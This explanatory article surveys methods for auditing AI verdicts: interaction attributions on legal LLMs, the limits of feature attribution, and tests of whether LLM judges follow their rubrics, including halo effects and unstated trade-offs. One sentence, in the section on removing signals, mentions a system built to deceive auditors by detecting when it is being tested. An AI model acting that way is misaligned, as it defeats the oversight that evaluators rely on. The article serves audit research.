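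The study tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B-Base and Deepseek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B-Instruct for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The researchers drew 100 cases at random for each task, from two English and three Chinese collections. They report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict. Interactions among only a few phrases accounted for most of the strength, and positive and negative effects largely cancelled each other out. The cancelled proportion ranged from 63% to 98% across models and datasets, except for SaulLM on one English dataset, where it was 30%.

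In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. SaulLM's verdict for Andy was assault and BAI-Law's was intentional injury. Both were correct under the relevant country's law, but the reliable share was only 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. "Bit" and "slightly injured" raised SaulLM's score for assault by 0.33 and 0.47, which is reasonable. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both relate to Bob's crime. All four are effects of single phrases, which the study also counts as interactions.

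In another case, Andy punched Bob into a coma during a fight. Both models again gave correct verdicts, and the reliable share was about 77% for each. However, SaulLM still used feelings as evidence of a crime. "Dissatisfaction" alone raised its score for assault by 0.30, compared with 0.79 for "threw a punch".

A third case shows why the reliable share is a poor summary. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM's verdict was robbery when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a programmer or a volunteer, although the victim's occupation should make no difference. Changing that one word and comparing the verdicts exposed the fault. The reliable share was almost the same either way, at 82.6% for the lawyer, where the verdict was right, and 82.9% for the programmer, where it was wrong.

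The share can also make a model look worse than it is, because effects that cancel still count in full. In the assault case, the shovel and the death together moved the score by only −0.11, but they added 1.97 to the unreliable strength. A model might treat "with a shovel" as evidence of assault, then cancel that effect when it processes the fact that Bob held the shovel. This would be good legal reasoning, but the metric would count both steps as unreliable.

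The scores also don't always determine a single set of interactions. The loan screen's formula is 10·I + 20·H + 30·(I and H), but the formula 10·H + 40·(I and H) + 10·(I or H) gives every applicant the same score. Both have three terms and a total strength of 60, so we can't choose between them by looking for the smallest total. If experts labelled income relevant and repayment history irrelevant, the reliable share would be 67% under the first formula and 75% under the second.

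These problems make the claim that over half of the interactions are unreliable less certain than the individual examples. The experts also picked simple, uncontroversial cases to avoid disputes over the labels, and for the detailed examples the researchers inserted emotional words and occupations to see whether the models would use them. Such examples show that a correct verdict can depend on the wrong phrases, but not how often this happens in ordinary legal texts. The models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

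### Longer inputs

Every extra signal doubles the number of combinations. Testing every combination of 10 phrases takes 1,024 requests, 20 phrases take about a million, and 100 take more than 10³⁰. Researchers can analyse longer texts only by making assumptions about which interactions exist.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter. Its running example is the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive values, but don't show that the two words are positive only together. Without "never", the review becomes negative.

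SPEX estimates coefficients from a Fourier transform, defined as

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S and |S∩T| is the number of signals that S and T share. For the loan screen, leaving out low debt, F({I, H}) = (0 − 10 − 20 + 60)/4 = 7.5. Multiplying by 4 recovers the AND interaction of 30. The coefficient for income is F({I}) = (0 − 10 + 20 − 60)/4 = −12.5, and multiplying by −2 recovers its Shapley value of 25.

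This detour reduces the effect of noise. An AND interaction of ten signals adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score contains independent random error, the result's error is 32 times as large as a single score's. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 scores, which reduces the error to 1/32 of a single score's.

The researchers design the maskings so that the coefficients fall into groups and the scores give each group's total. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. The researchers identify that coefficient by repeating the measurements with the masks of certain inputs reversed. Each reversal flips the coefficient's sign if its set of inputs includes an odd number of the reversed ones, so the pattern of flips reveals the set. Engineers use the same mathematics to correct errors in transmitted messages.

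SPEX extends the analysis from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the proportion of variance in the masked scores that the fitted formula explains. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that ignore interactions. In one test, they gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that puzzle instead.

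SPEX still needs about 20,000 requests to analyse a single verdict with 100 inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions among many inputs usually come with interactions among subsets of those inputs. In 20 samples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks, more than 80% of the expected smaller interactions were among the strongest. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's scores on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Gradient-boosted trees are a standard prediction method that builds up combinations one signal at a time. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy, and the results were on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum. The researchers also applied the method to components inside a network.

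Both shortcuts can fail when their assumptions are false. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and Butler and colleagues found that the trees did worse on rules with a few large interactions but no smaller ones to build on. One such rule is a fraud check that flags an application when exactly one of two forms is signed. Neither signature has any effect when averaged over the other form, so the trees have no smaller effect to build on. An auditor should therefore test the fitted formula on held-out maskings. If the formula predicts them badly, the auditor should not conclude that an interaction missing from it is absent from the system.

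### What it means to remove a signal

Removing a phrase can produce a text unlike anything the system would normally receive. The AND effect of a single phrase comes from comparing a text that keeps only that phrase with one that keeps none of the selected phrases. For "with a shovel" in the assault case, the first text has Andy's axe, his bite and the injury all masked. A model asked what crime Andy committed then has little except the shovel to use as evidence, so favouring assault may be a sensible guess. This does not show that the model confuses Andy with Bob when it reads the whole story.

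Chen, Huang and colleagues reply that masking is common practice and that analysts limit it to short examples, but common use does not make the masked texts realistic. Their placeholder for a masked phrase is a set of numbers trained to make the interactions as sparse as possible, so part of the sparsity may come from the placeholder. The proof that few interactions matter also assumes that the model's confidence does not drop much on masked inputs, but the researchers chose phrases whose joint removal substantially changes the verdict.

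A better solution is to replace a signal with a realistic alternative, as the occupation test did. The loan screen avoids the problem because "no" is an ordinary value for each of its signals. Realistic replacements also make it harder for a system built to deceive auditors to detect a test.

The results also depend on the alternative, which researchers call the baseline. It might be an applicant with none of the signals, a typical applicant or someone else. The table gives the Shapley values and the AND interaction for the same approved applicant under three baselines. Low debt gets zero under all three.

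| Baseline | Income | Repayment history | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither signal | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| The average over applicants, half of whom have each signal independently | 16.25 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| An applicant with a good repayment history but insufficient income | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, removing a signal means averaging over applicants with and without it. The average score is 22.5, so only 37.5 of the 60 points are left to explain. In the third row, the baseline already has a good repayment history, so that signal explains none of the difference, and the interaction disappears too. Each row is correct, but for a different question. The third, for example, shows why the bank approved this applicant and refused another with an equally good repayment history.

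Software often chooses the baseline automatically, so the choice is easy to overlook. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, uses the distribution of the training data as its baseline. Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's slope along a line from the baseline to the case, usually starts from a single example such as an all-black image. The baseline is part of the result, so an audit report that gives attributions without it is incomplete.

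### What attributions cannot tell

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a signal changed. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the system is sensitive to a signal it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at answering these questions.

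Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its signals, each signal gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Completeness causes trouble, for example, when a lender scores applicants on annual income alone. Suppose an income of zero scores 0 and an income of $50,000 scores 60. With zero as the baseline, every complete method must give the $50,000 income an attribution of 60, whether the score keeps rising above $50,000 or peaks there and falls. An applicant who earns $50,000 therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

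An attribution of zero can also mislead. The screen described earlier adds 20 points for low debt if the applicant is salaried and subtracts 20 if they own a business. Suppose a salaried applicant with low debt is compared to a baseline of a business owner with high debt. Low debt lowers the score by 20 if it changes before the salary and raises it by 20 if it changes after, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet this applicant would lose 20 points by taking on more debt. An auditor could detect this dependence by computing the AND interaction of salary and low debt, which is 40. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that made a similar mistake, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

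The theorem applies when signals are continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and the class of possible models is flexible enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. For a linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also concerns what a method can guarantee across all models in the class, so an attribution might still be informative about a particular system. The researchers therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that the methods could fail there too.

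One proposed approach is to define the question and then query the model directly, many times if necessary. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the auditor submits the same application with a higher income. If there are only a few yes/no signals, the auditor can try every combination and record the scores in a table. That table already contains the answers, and reducing it to one number per signal, as attributions do, loses information. Attributions are more useful for choosing which signals to test when there are too many to try them all.

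Overlapping signals create a separate problem for ranking by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated signals can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of signals. The researchers verified the four-line central argument with the proof-checking software Lean. It starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different signals. If good repayment histories and low debt always occur together in a bank's records, one training run may produce a model that relies on history and the next a model that relies on debt, with the same accuracy. A ranking faithful to each model would have to change between them, so it could not be stable. If an auditor expects the bank to retrain its model, it is more honest to leave the two signals unranked.

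## Checking an overall verdict against the judge's own criterion scores

With the methods described so far, the auditor has to decide which signals to measure. An LLM judge that works from a rubric often provides these signals, because it scores each criterion as well as giving an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the rubric, the criterion scores should predict it. The auditor can check this with one regression on the judge's existing output.

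### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the strength of this relationship schematic adherence. Let oᵢ be the overall verdict in judgement i, expressed as a number, and let fᵢⱼ be the score on criterion j. They fit two formulas. The linear one is a weighted sum with an error term ε:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ·fᵢⱼ + εᵢ.

The polynomial one adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair:

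oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ·fᵢⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼⱼ·fᵢⱼ² + Σⱼ<ₗ βⱼₗ·fᵢⱼ·fᵢₗ + εᵢ.

The squares allow a criterion to matter more at one end of its scale, and the products allow two criteria to interact. For each formula, the researchers calculate the share of the variance in the verdicts that it explains,

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²,

where ôᵢ is the formula's prediction and ō is the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values. On the same data this is always the polynomial's, since the linear formula is a special case of it.

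On the loan screen, the linear formula explains 89% of the variance in the scores. The polynomial explains all of it because it includes the product I·H. A large gap between the two percentages suggests an interaction or a curve. If both percentages are low, the verdict depends on something that neither formula contains.

### Four judges on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues applied the test to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. An LLM judge compared each answer from a model with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single response, the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how to weight these criteria for the question, and then gave an overall verdict. Every comparison used five labels, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to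 5.

The four judges are models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The researchers ran two of the judges with and without a reasoning phase before the answer.

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
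| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products added less than four percentage points for any judge, so simple interactions between criteria explain little of what the weighted sum missed. The researchers also report that the judges ignored conciseness in their overall verdicts, although it was one of the rubric's five criteria.

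The paper concludes that many popular judges do not apply their rubrics as instructed. For conciseness, that seems fair. The unexplained variance is harder to interpret. The rubric may not settle the verdict when criteria conflict, because the prompt gives no weights and tells the judge to choose them for each question. A judge can follow that instruction perfectly and the regression can still fit its verdicts badly. Suppose half the questions are factual and half are creative, and the verdict equals the correctness score on the factual ones and the style score on the creative ones. If the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the regression gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains only half the variance. Adding squares and products of the scores does not help, because the formula still leaves out the type of question. The paper also defines a version of the test that fits separate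 weights for each cluster of similar questions, which would be fairer for this prompt, but the figures in the table come from one formula for all questions.

### The halo effect

Raters often let a general impression of a person or a text influence their scores on separate qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite work on it in human raters from as early as 1920. A judge that rates an essay highly overall may also give it high scores for grammar, argument and vocabulary, even if its grammar is poor.

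In the Arena-Hard study, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues describe this as the rubric's criteria collapsing into far fewer underlying factors. When scores are this closely correlated, it is hard to separate their weights in the overall verdict, just as it is hard to separate the weights of repayment history and low debt in records where the two coincide.

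The variance inflation factor measures how much a criterion's overlap with the others adds to the uncertainty in its estimated weight. For criterion j it equals 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of that criterion's variance that the other criteria predict. The overlap multiplies the margin of error on the weight by the square root of this factor. With only two criteria that correlate at 0.93, the factor is 7.4 and the margin of error is 2.7 times as wide as with uncorrelated scores.

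Scores from real rubrics can overlap much more. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) examined three LLMs that scored university students' work on coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, and terminology and clarity. The three scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. The study's regression used them to predict instructors' grades, not the LLMs' own verdicts, but overlapping scores make the weights unreliable in either case. For Qwen, the coverage score had an inflation factor of 44.6, which means that the other two scores predicted about 98% of its variance and that the margin of error on its weight was 6.7 times as wide as it would have been with uncorrelated scores. For DeepSeek, terminology received a weight of −0.12, as if clearer terminology lowered the grade, although every model's terminology scores correlated positively with the grades when taken alone.

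High correlations between criterion scores can come from a halo effect or from accurate judging, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations in an audit of 12 LLM judges. He calculated the expected score on each criterion from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then subtracted it from the actual score to get a residual. If a judge's residuals are still correlated across criteria, a halo effect is the more likely explanation. On 977 Portuguese essays, the residuals correlated at 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 for the raw scores.

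It is unclear whether LLM judges are worse than people in this respect. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison, which used different essays and rubrics for the humans and the machines, suggested they were about as bad or worse. When he then had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters on the same traits, the judges did better. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. He considers the question unresolved, partly because the human figures changed from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when he calculated the expected scores for humans and machines together. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect in his test.

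The strong correlations also make the low fits on Arena-Hard more puzzling. In the example of the judge that switches between correctness and style, a correlation of 0.93 between those two scores would raise the R² from 0.50 to about 0.97, because it hardly matters which score the judge uses when they nearly always agree. So if the correlations hold within single judgements, changing weights can't account for the 60% or 90% of the variance left unexplained, and the verdicts must contain a great deal of noise or depend on something outside the rubric. But the correlations may not hold within single judgements, because averages over many questions can correlate very highly even when single scores are noisy.

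### Conversion to rankings

The published Arena-Hard ranking does not use the raw verdicts. It converts them to Elo-style ratings, named after the system for rating chess players. The conversion first turns each five-point verdict into a win or a loss and counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model,

Pr(A beats B) = σ(a − b),

where a and b are the ratings of the two models, and finally turns the ratings into expected win rates against the baseline. After this conversion, the linear formula explained 99.8% of the variance and the polynomial explained 100%.

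Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty because it forces the models into a consistent order, even where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen, but averaging alone is enough to produce most of the improvement. Suppose differences between models account for 10% of the variance in single verdicts, the criterion scores capture those differences exactly, and the other 90% is random noise. Averaging each model's verdicts over 500 questions reduces the noise variance from 90 units to 0.18 and leaves the 10 units from real differences unchanged. The criterion scores then explain 10/10.18, or about 98%, of the variance in the averages.

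The polynomial's perfect score may be even less informative. With five criteria, the formula has 21 coefficients: one intercept, five linear terms, five squares and ten products. The first set had 12 models, and if each model contributes one point to the regression, the formula can fit any 12 verdicts exactly.

A judge's criterion scores can thus fit its rankings almost perfectly even when they have little to do with its individual verdicts. This may not matter to someone who wants to know which model is better on average. For a student with one essay or an applicant with one loan application, only the fit to individual verdicts matters.

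### High fits that may mislead

Bhat and Varma found much higher fits in *What makes the whole?*, a paper on the site of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They tested four models as judges, using three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in the overall quality scores, but they concluded that this is weak evidence that the judges build the overall score from its parts.

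In an extreme case, a judge forms one general impression of a text and reports it as the overall score. It then fills in five criterion scores by copying the impression and adding random noise to each, with a quarter of the impression's variance. A regression of the overall score on the criterion scores explains 95% of the variance and gives each criterion a weight of about 0.19. The judge appears to weigh all five criteria equally, but none of the criterion scores influenced the verdict.

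A regression cannot detect this, because it only measures whether the numbers vary together. The problem is greater here than in *JudgeProfile*, because a judge that writes all its scores in one response can adjust them to fit each other. Cao and colleagues collected the attribute readings in separate requests. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a criterion's position in the prompt's list also significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

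Bhat and Varma also ranked the traits by their apparent importance to the LLM judges and to humans, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of trait pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their values ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. With five traits there are ten pairs, so even 0.20 would mean that the rankings agreed on six pairs and disagreed on four.

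A low tau between the judges' fitted trait rankings and people's is weak evidence that they weigh traits differently, unless each judge's ranking is stable in a split-half test. The halo effect makes scores on different traits highly correlated, so two raters with the same priorities may get different fitted rankings.

The rubric's structure also explained 38.4% of the variation in how overall scores related to criterion scores, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. A high R² may therefore be due more to the rubric's structure than to the judge.

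### Why the two studies can differ

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in ways that affect R². On Arena-Hard, a judge compares two answers to an open-ended question and may change its weights from one question to the next. Bhat and Varma's judges gave quality scores on narrower tasks, where fixed weights are more plausible.

R² also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose a judge applies the same weighted sum to every text, with the same amount of random error in its verdicts. If the texts range from terrible to excellent, the variance of the weighted sum might be nine times that of the error, which gives an R² of 0.9. If the texts are similar in quality, the two variances might be equal, which gives an R² of 0.5. R² values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even when the judge and its rule are the same.

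Noise lowers the fit only if it enters after the judge has scored the criteria. If a judge misreads an answer and lowers both its correctness score and its verdict, the two still agree. A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), ran each judge five times to measure its natural variation. It treats the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores don't explain as bias and measures it as √(1 − R²), which is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini's published fit. This may wrongly count a judge as biased when it changed how it weighted the criteria to follow its prompt.

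Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever their software could not read a judge's answer. These ties made up 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, but between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the setting. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of its judgements, often because it wrote that safety did not apply.

False ties can raise or lower the fit. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow a weighted sum of its criterion scores exactly, but 13% of the verdicts are unreadable and count as ties, while the criterion scores survive. If wins and losses balance, R² falls from 1 to 0.87. If one side usually wins, so that the average verdict is two standard deviations from a tie, R² falls to about 0.57, because each false tie is then a large error. But if the whole response is unreadable, all six scores become ties together and match exactly, which can make a poor fit look better.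 DeepSeek's failure rates in the first setting ranged only from 13.3% to 13.7% across criteria, which suggests that whole responses usually failed. Unreadable answers are therefore a doubtful explanation for its low fit.

Human grading records can have similar faults. *Autorubric* uses regression to recover the points per criterion from teaching assistants' marks. The regression explained at least 98.5% of the variance on three exam questions but only 54.2% on the fourth. One cause was that 13 students had received full marks even though the record showed them failing every criterion. According to *Autorubric*, the graders had marked these answers as a whole and never filled in the criteria.

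A low fit is thus a reason to investigate, and the auditor can test the likely causes in turn. Dropping unreadable responses removes the false ties, and fitting each type of question separately allows the weights to differ between types. Repeating the same requests shows how much the verdict varies when the criterion scores stay the same. If these steps leave much unexplained, the auditor can add suspected outside signals, such as answer length, to the regression. If adding length sharply improves the fit, the judge is probably using something outside the rubric.

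### Changing one quality at a time

To show that the criteria produced the verdict, the auditor has to change one quality of an answer and compare the judge's scores before and after, because a regression on existing output cannot establish this. Suppose the fitted weight of correctness is 0.4. The auditor inserts a factual error into an answer, keeps its length and style the same, and submits both versions. If the correctness score falls by two points, the verdict should fall by 0.8.

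If the correctness score falls but the verdict doesn't change, the fitted weight was misleading. If the correctness score doesn't change either, the judge probably missed the error, which is a failure of reading rather than weighting. If the scores for style and completeness also fall, the likely cause is a halo effect. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges of generated text this way, using 18 types of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality. It found that the judges confused different criteria.

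Bhat and Varma ran a test of this kind, deliberately degrading one trait of a text. The verdicts did not reliably change as the fitted weights implied, despite the high R². This result is stronger evidence than the comparison with human rankings because it does not depend on separating the weights of overlapping scores.

An auditor also needs edits that should make no difference. Otherwise a judge that changes its verdict after any edit at all would look admirably sensitive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore report two numbers for each judge J:

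S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits T that preserve the quality in question,

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits T that change it.

Here x is the original text and Tx is the edited text. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that always switches has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither number can replace the other, and averaging them would give both of these useless judges the same score.

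Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. With the judges set to ignore harmless edits at least 90% of the time, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven detected a change more often when a claim became broader (for example, covering all river basins instead of one) than when it became more certain (for example, "may improve" became "substantially and consistently improves"). The difference in R was 0.121.

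These figures concern a single quality, and they depend partly on how coarse the verdict is. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and converted it to a verdict with a fixed cut-off, so a change in score that didn't cross the cut-off counted as no change. An auditor who has access to the scores should record them too.

It is also hard to change only one quality. Removing a key fact from a summary makes it less complete, but also shorter and perhaps less coherent, so a judge could reasonably lower several scores. People should therefore check the edited versions before the judge sees them, or an auditor could mistake the effects of a clumsy edit for a halo effect. Hu and colleagues had human annotators check the effect of their edits.

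## When the declared criteria do not settle the verdict

An auditor can check a verdict against a rubric only if the rubric implies one, and some rubrics don't. For example, a rubric can list accuracy and brevity as criteria without specifying how to choose between a more accurate answer and a shorter one. A judge that picks a winner then relies on an unwritten trade-off. This is one reason schematic adherence can be low even for a judge that follows its instructions.

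*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without stating the premise the choice requires. The term describes the judge's output, not its reasoning or intent.

### Testing whether a rubric determines a winner

In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer passes two of them.

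| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| A's score minus B's | | | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The rubric permits both weightings and everything between them. Under the first, A wins 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second, B wins by the same margin. A's score minus B's can take any value from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric does not determine a winner. Scoring the criteria more carefully would not help, because nobody disputes the passes and fails.

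The general test starts from the set of permitted weightings, W. The weights in each weighting are at least zero, add up to 1 and obey any limits that the rubric states, such as "correctness counts at least as much as style". Let xₖ be A's score on criterion k minus B's. The auditor then calculates

lowest difference = min Σₖ wₖ·xₖ and highest difference = max Σₖ wₖ·xₖ,

where both run over all the weightings w in W. If the lowest difference is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting. If the highest is below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric supports no strict verdict. When the limits are linear inequalities, each calculation is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve.

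The idea comes from decision analysis, where people often cannot give exact weights. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) describes "preference programming", which turns incomplete information about weights and scores into linear constraints and uses them to eliminate options. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines two kinds of preference. One option is "necessarily preferred" to another if it is at least as good under every scoring function that fits the person's stated preferences, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one of them. Pan and colleagues use the necessary version and require the winner to be strictly better.

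Partial information about weights can be enough to settle a verdict. Suppose a bank ranks applicants by a weighted sum of income, repayment history and low debt, where each signal scores 0 or 1 and the weights sum to 1. Under its policy, each signal weighs at least 0.1 and history weighs at least as much as income. One applicant has a good history and low debt, and another has only sufficient income. The first applicant wins under any weights the policy allows, by a margin of at least 0.1, which occurs when history and income each weigh 0.45 and low debt weighs 0.1. Without the requirement about history, income could weigh 0.8, and the second applicant would win by 0.6. The policy would then not settle the comparison, because other permitted weights would still favour the first applicant.

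In the strictest case, the rubric specifies only that every criterion has a weight above zero. Answer A then wins only if it is better than answer B on at least one criterion and worse on none, which economists call Pareto dominance. A weight of zero could cancel A's only advantage. If some criteria favour A and others favour B, the verdict is left open. With five criteria, each of which can favour A, B or neither, there are 243 possible patterns. Each answer dominates in 31 of them, the two are equal in one, and the criteria conflict in the other 180.

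The test assumes that the intended rule is a weighted sum. If an unsafe answer always loses under a rubric, that veto settles many conflicts whatever the weights are, and an auditor who ran only the linear programs would wrongly call those conflicts undecided. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes, priority orders and interactions need separate rules.

The test also requires clear criterion scores. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". Different political traditions understand these terms differently, so a judge has to choose an interpretation before there are any scores to weigh.

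### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether LLM judges withhold a verdict when they should. It contains simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and five pass/fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. A program writes the answers and checks that each one passes exactly the intended criteria. For example, two answers correctly state whether 66 or 11 is larger, but one omits a required supporting fact and the other exceeds the word limit with filler.

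In the main test, the prompt stated whether answer A was better, answer B was better or they were equal on each criterion, but did not include the answers themselves. It also gave the Pareto rule in full and told the models not to infer weights or priorities or take a majority vote. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the model had to reply that the rule did not decide between them.

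Six open-weight models took this test without written reasoning. All six answered correctly on all 2,855 control pairs, where one answer dominated or the two were equal. But they named a winner in some of the 1,345 conflicts, from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

The researchers then swapped the labels A and B to see which of these choices were stable. Across models, 577 choices stayed the same, and every one was for the answer that was better on more criteria. The models therefore behaved as if they were taking the majority vote that the prompt had forbidden. No model made a stable choice on any of the 518 pairs where the criteria were evenly split.

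Only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported choices the models made in the original order fit the majority pattern. Many of the others depended on position. GLM-4-9B, for instance, chose the first answer in both orders on 766 pairs. The test also cannot distinguish vote counting from careless reading, because a model that overlooks the one criterion favouring B will see a clear win for A and produce the same majority pattern. Pan and colleagues say that the pattern does not identify an internal mechanism.

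Written reasoning almost eliminated the errors. The researchers gave three models all 243 patterns in three formats, in both orders and with three random seeds. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts with reasoning off, and in two with reasoning on. In one of those two, Qwen3-8B overlooked a criterion that favoured B. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still went with the majority. The format also mattered when reasoning was off. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when it received the comparisons as labels, but in only 8% when they were in a table.

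### Premises left unstated

In ordinary use, AI judges are rarely told to withhold a verdict. When Pan and colleagues asked the six models only which answer was better overall, and allowed a tie, the models picked a winner in at least 97% of the hardest conflicts. The hardest conflicts were pairs of answers that would stay undecided even if correctness had at least as much weight as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other criteria.

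The models did not resolve these conflicts with a consistent rule either. Swapping the two answers changed 22% to 65% of their verdicts, beyond the changes on exact repeats. At least 13% of each model's choices on these conflicts did not fit any single set of weights, and for Phi-4-14B the figure was 32%.

The researchers also tested a frontier model with reasoning, GPT-6.1-sol, on the text of the answers. They presented 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 judgements. Under the explicit Pareto rule, the model named no winners. When the prompt left the trade-offs open and allowed an explanation, it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of those (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the premise behind its choice. Misreading explains few of the 176 verdicts, since the model reported all five comparisons correctly in 153 of them.

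Its choices again followed how many criteria favoured each answer. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% with two against one and 96% with four against one. When it named a winner in an uneven conflict, it always chose the answer that most of the criteria favoured.

The 29.8% figure is evidence of poor disclosure but not of disobedience, because the model was allowed but not required to withhold a verdict, and it was not asked to state its premise. Asking for one might lower the figure considerably. The model also stated a premise more often when it judged real answers. On pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, it did so in 29 of the 36 cases where it reported a conflict and still named a winner.

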